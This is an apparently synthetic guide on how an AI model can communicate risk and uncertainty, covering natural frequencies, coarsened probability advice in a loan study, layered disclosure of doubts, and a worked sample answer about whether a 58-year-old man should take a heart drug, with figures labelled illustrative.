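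*Natural frequencies* present a risk as counts of people from a single group. They are most useful when someone has to combine several probabilities, as with a medical test. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, the test detects 90% of cases, and 9% of healthy people also test positive. Counts make it easier to see how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, about 89 also test positive. Only 9 of the 98 people with positive results, or about 9%, have the disease, though many people would guess from the percentages that someone with a positive result probably has it.

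Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage's *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995) found that natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 46%. A later review by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) found a rise from 4% to 24%, so most people still got such problems wrong. The assistant should therefore do the calculation itself and use natural frequencies to explain it. The format matters less for a single risk. Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz (2011) found that people understood the benefits and harms of drugs slightly better from percentages than from natural frequencies. Frequencies can also make a risk feel more threatening, as they did for the psychologists and psychiatrists deciding whether to discharge a patient. An assistant that uses them for a drug's side effects should use them for its benefits too.

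People sometimes make better decisions with less information. Dreyfuss and Hoong (*Calibrated Coarsening*, 2025) had 150 loan specialists decide whether to approve applications, with a small bonus for each correct decision. Some saw no AI advice, some saw the AI's probability that the applicant would repay, and some saw only whether that probability was above or below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, specialists decided about 7% faster than those who saw the probability itself and were right 4 percentage points more often. They were right 6 points more often than those without AI advice.

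Showing less information can help because people don't use exact probabilities well. A specialist who distrusts the AI might reject a loan applicant with a 55% chance of repaying but approve one with an 85% chance. If both applications are marked only "above 50%", the specialist is more likely to approve both. Specialists who saw cut-offs of 30% or 70% did worse than those who saw 50%, which was the right threshold in this case because both kinds of error were equally bad.

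That condition rarely holds for personal advice. The threshold for the heart drug can be 5% or 20%, depending on how bad a man considers a bleed, so no single cut-off would suit everyone. The loan specialists also had no useful information that the AI lacked, whereas someone choosing a job or a treatment usually has some. An assistant can get some of the benefit by comparing the risk with the user's own threshold, for example "your risk is above the level at which the drug is worth taking for you", and giving the number as well. The user can then correct the threshold or the number.

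### What would change the advice, and where to put the detail

A sensitivity analysis can produce a long table, but most users need only one or two lines. The assistant could tell the engineer with the start-up offer, "I'd stay in your job unless you think the start-up has at least a 59% chance of succeeding." This is easier to use than a full set of scores because she can see which of her beliefs to examine. It also reduces the influence of the assistant's own estimate of 30%, since she only has to decide whether the true chance is above or below 59%. She might still anchor on the 59%, which is another reason to ask for her estimate first.

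The choice of which doubts to show also matters. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people about how they deal with doubtful claims in long AI answers. The interviewees wanted to see the most important doubts first and open more detail when they needed it. The researchers then built a system that does this, explains why each claim might be wrong, and suggests what to do about it. When 18 people used it to check an answer in limited time, they worked more efficiently and found the task less demanding than with ordinary confidence markings.

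The test concerned factual claims, not probabilities and value weights, but the same approach suits a recommendation that states them. The summary at the top should give the recommendation and the few numbers that would reverse it if changed within their plausible ranges. If the assistant leaves one of those numbers out of the summary, it may hide an awkward assumption in the detail. The full calculation should be one click away, where a doctor or a relative who doubts the advice can find it.

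### A sample answer

Suppose the man of 58 has asked about the heart drug. Before giving any figures, the assistant asked how bad a serious bleed would be for him compared with a heart attack, and whether he would mind taking a pill every day. It might then write (the figures are illustrative):

> I'd take the drug. Given what you've told me, the benefit outweighs the risk, though for most men it makes no difference either way.
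>
> Out of 100 men like you, over the next ten years:
>
> - Without the drug, about 15 have a heart attack and 85 don't.
> - With the drug, about 12 have a heart attack and 88 don't.
> - The drug causes a serious bleed in about 1.
>
> The 15 comes from records of men your age with similar blood pressure and family history. The true figure for men like you could be from 8 to 25, and I'd give the same advice across that range.
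>
> You said that a serious bleed would be about as bad as a heart attack, and that you wouldn't mind a daily pill. I'd advise against the drug if a bleed seemed more than three times as bad to you, or if you'd accept an extra 2-in-100 chance of a heart attack to avoid ten years of pills. I'd check with your doctor before starting, and mention any stomach ulcer or serious bleed you've had, because the drug may then be riskier for you.
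>
> *Show the working*
>
> The drug prevents about one heart attack in five and causes a serious bleed in 1% of men. If the two are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when your risk of a heart attack is above 1% ÷ 20% = 5%. I gave the pill itself no weight. If your risk is only 8%, the two limits above fall to 1.6 times as bad and 0.6 in 100.

The advice comes first so that a man who reads only one line still gets it. It contains no number and works like the loan specialists' two categories, except that the cutoff between "take it" and "don't" depends on his priorities. Telling him that the drug makes no difference to most men keeps him from expecting too much of it.

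The counts all refer to the same 100 men, so he can compare them directly. Giving both the 15 and the 12 shows him that the treatment prevents three heart attacks per 100 men, a benefit that "a fifth fewer heart attacks" might make seem larger. Stating how many men do and don't have a heart attack avoids a one-sided description, which can change people's choices as well as a model's.

The range shows him how good the evidence is, and the next sentence explains that this uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. The answer omits "I'm 90% confident" because he might take it as a sign that someone has already checked the figures.

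The assistant states his priorities in his own terms, as comparisons between a bleed, a heart attack and a daily pill. "Freedom from pills: 0%" would express the same value weight, but a mistake in it would be harder for him to notice. Because the assistant attributes the comparisons to him, he can say, "No, I meant that a bleed would be worse."

The limits show him how far his view would have to shift before the advice changed. The question about ulcers is about a fact he may know and the assistant doesn't, and it directs him to someone who can act on the answer.

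The working is for anyone who wants to check the answer. It contains the formula, the weight the assistant gave the pill, and the less favourable case in which his risk is only 8%. His doctor can replace the 15% with a better estimate and see whether the new figure is still above 5%.
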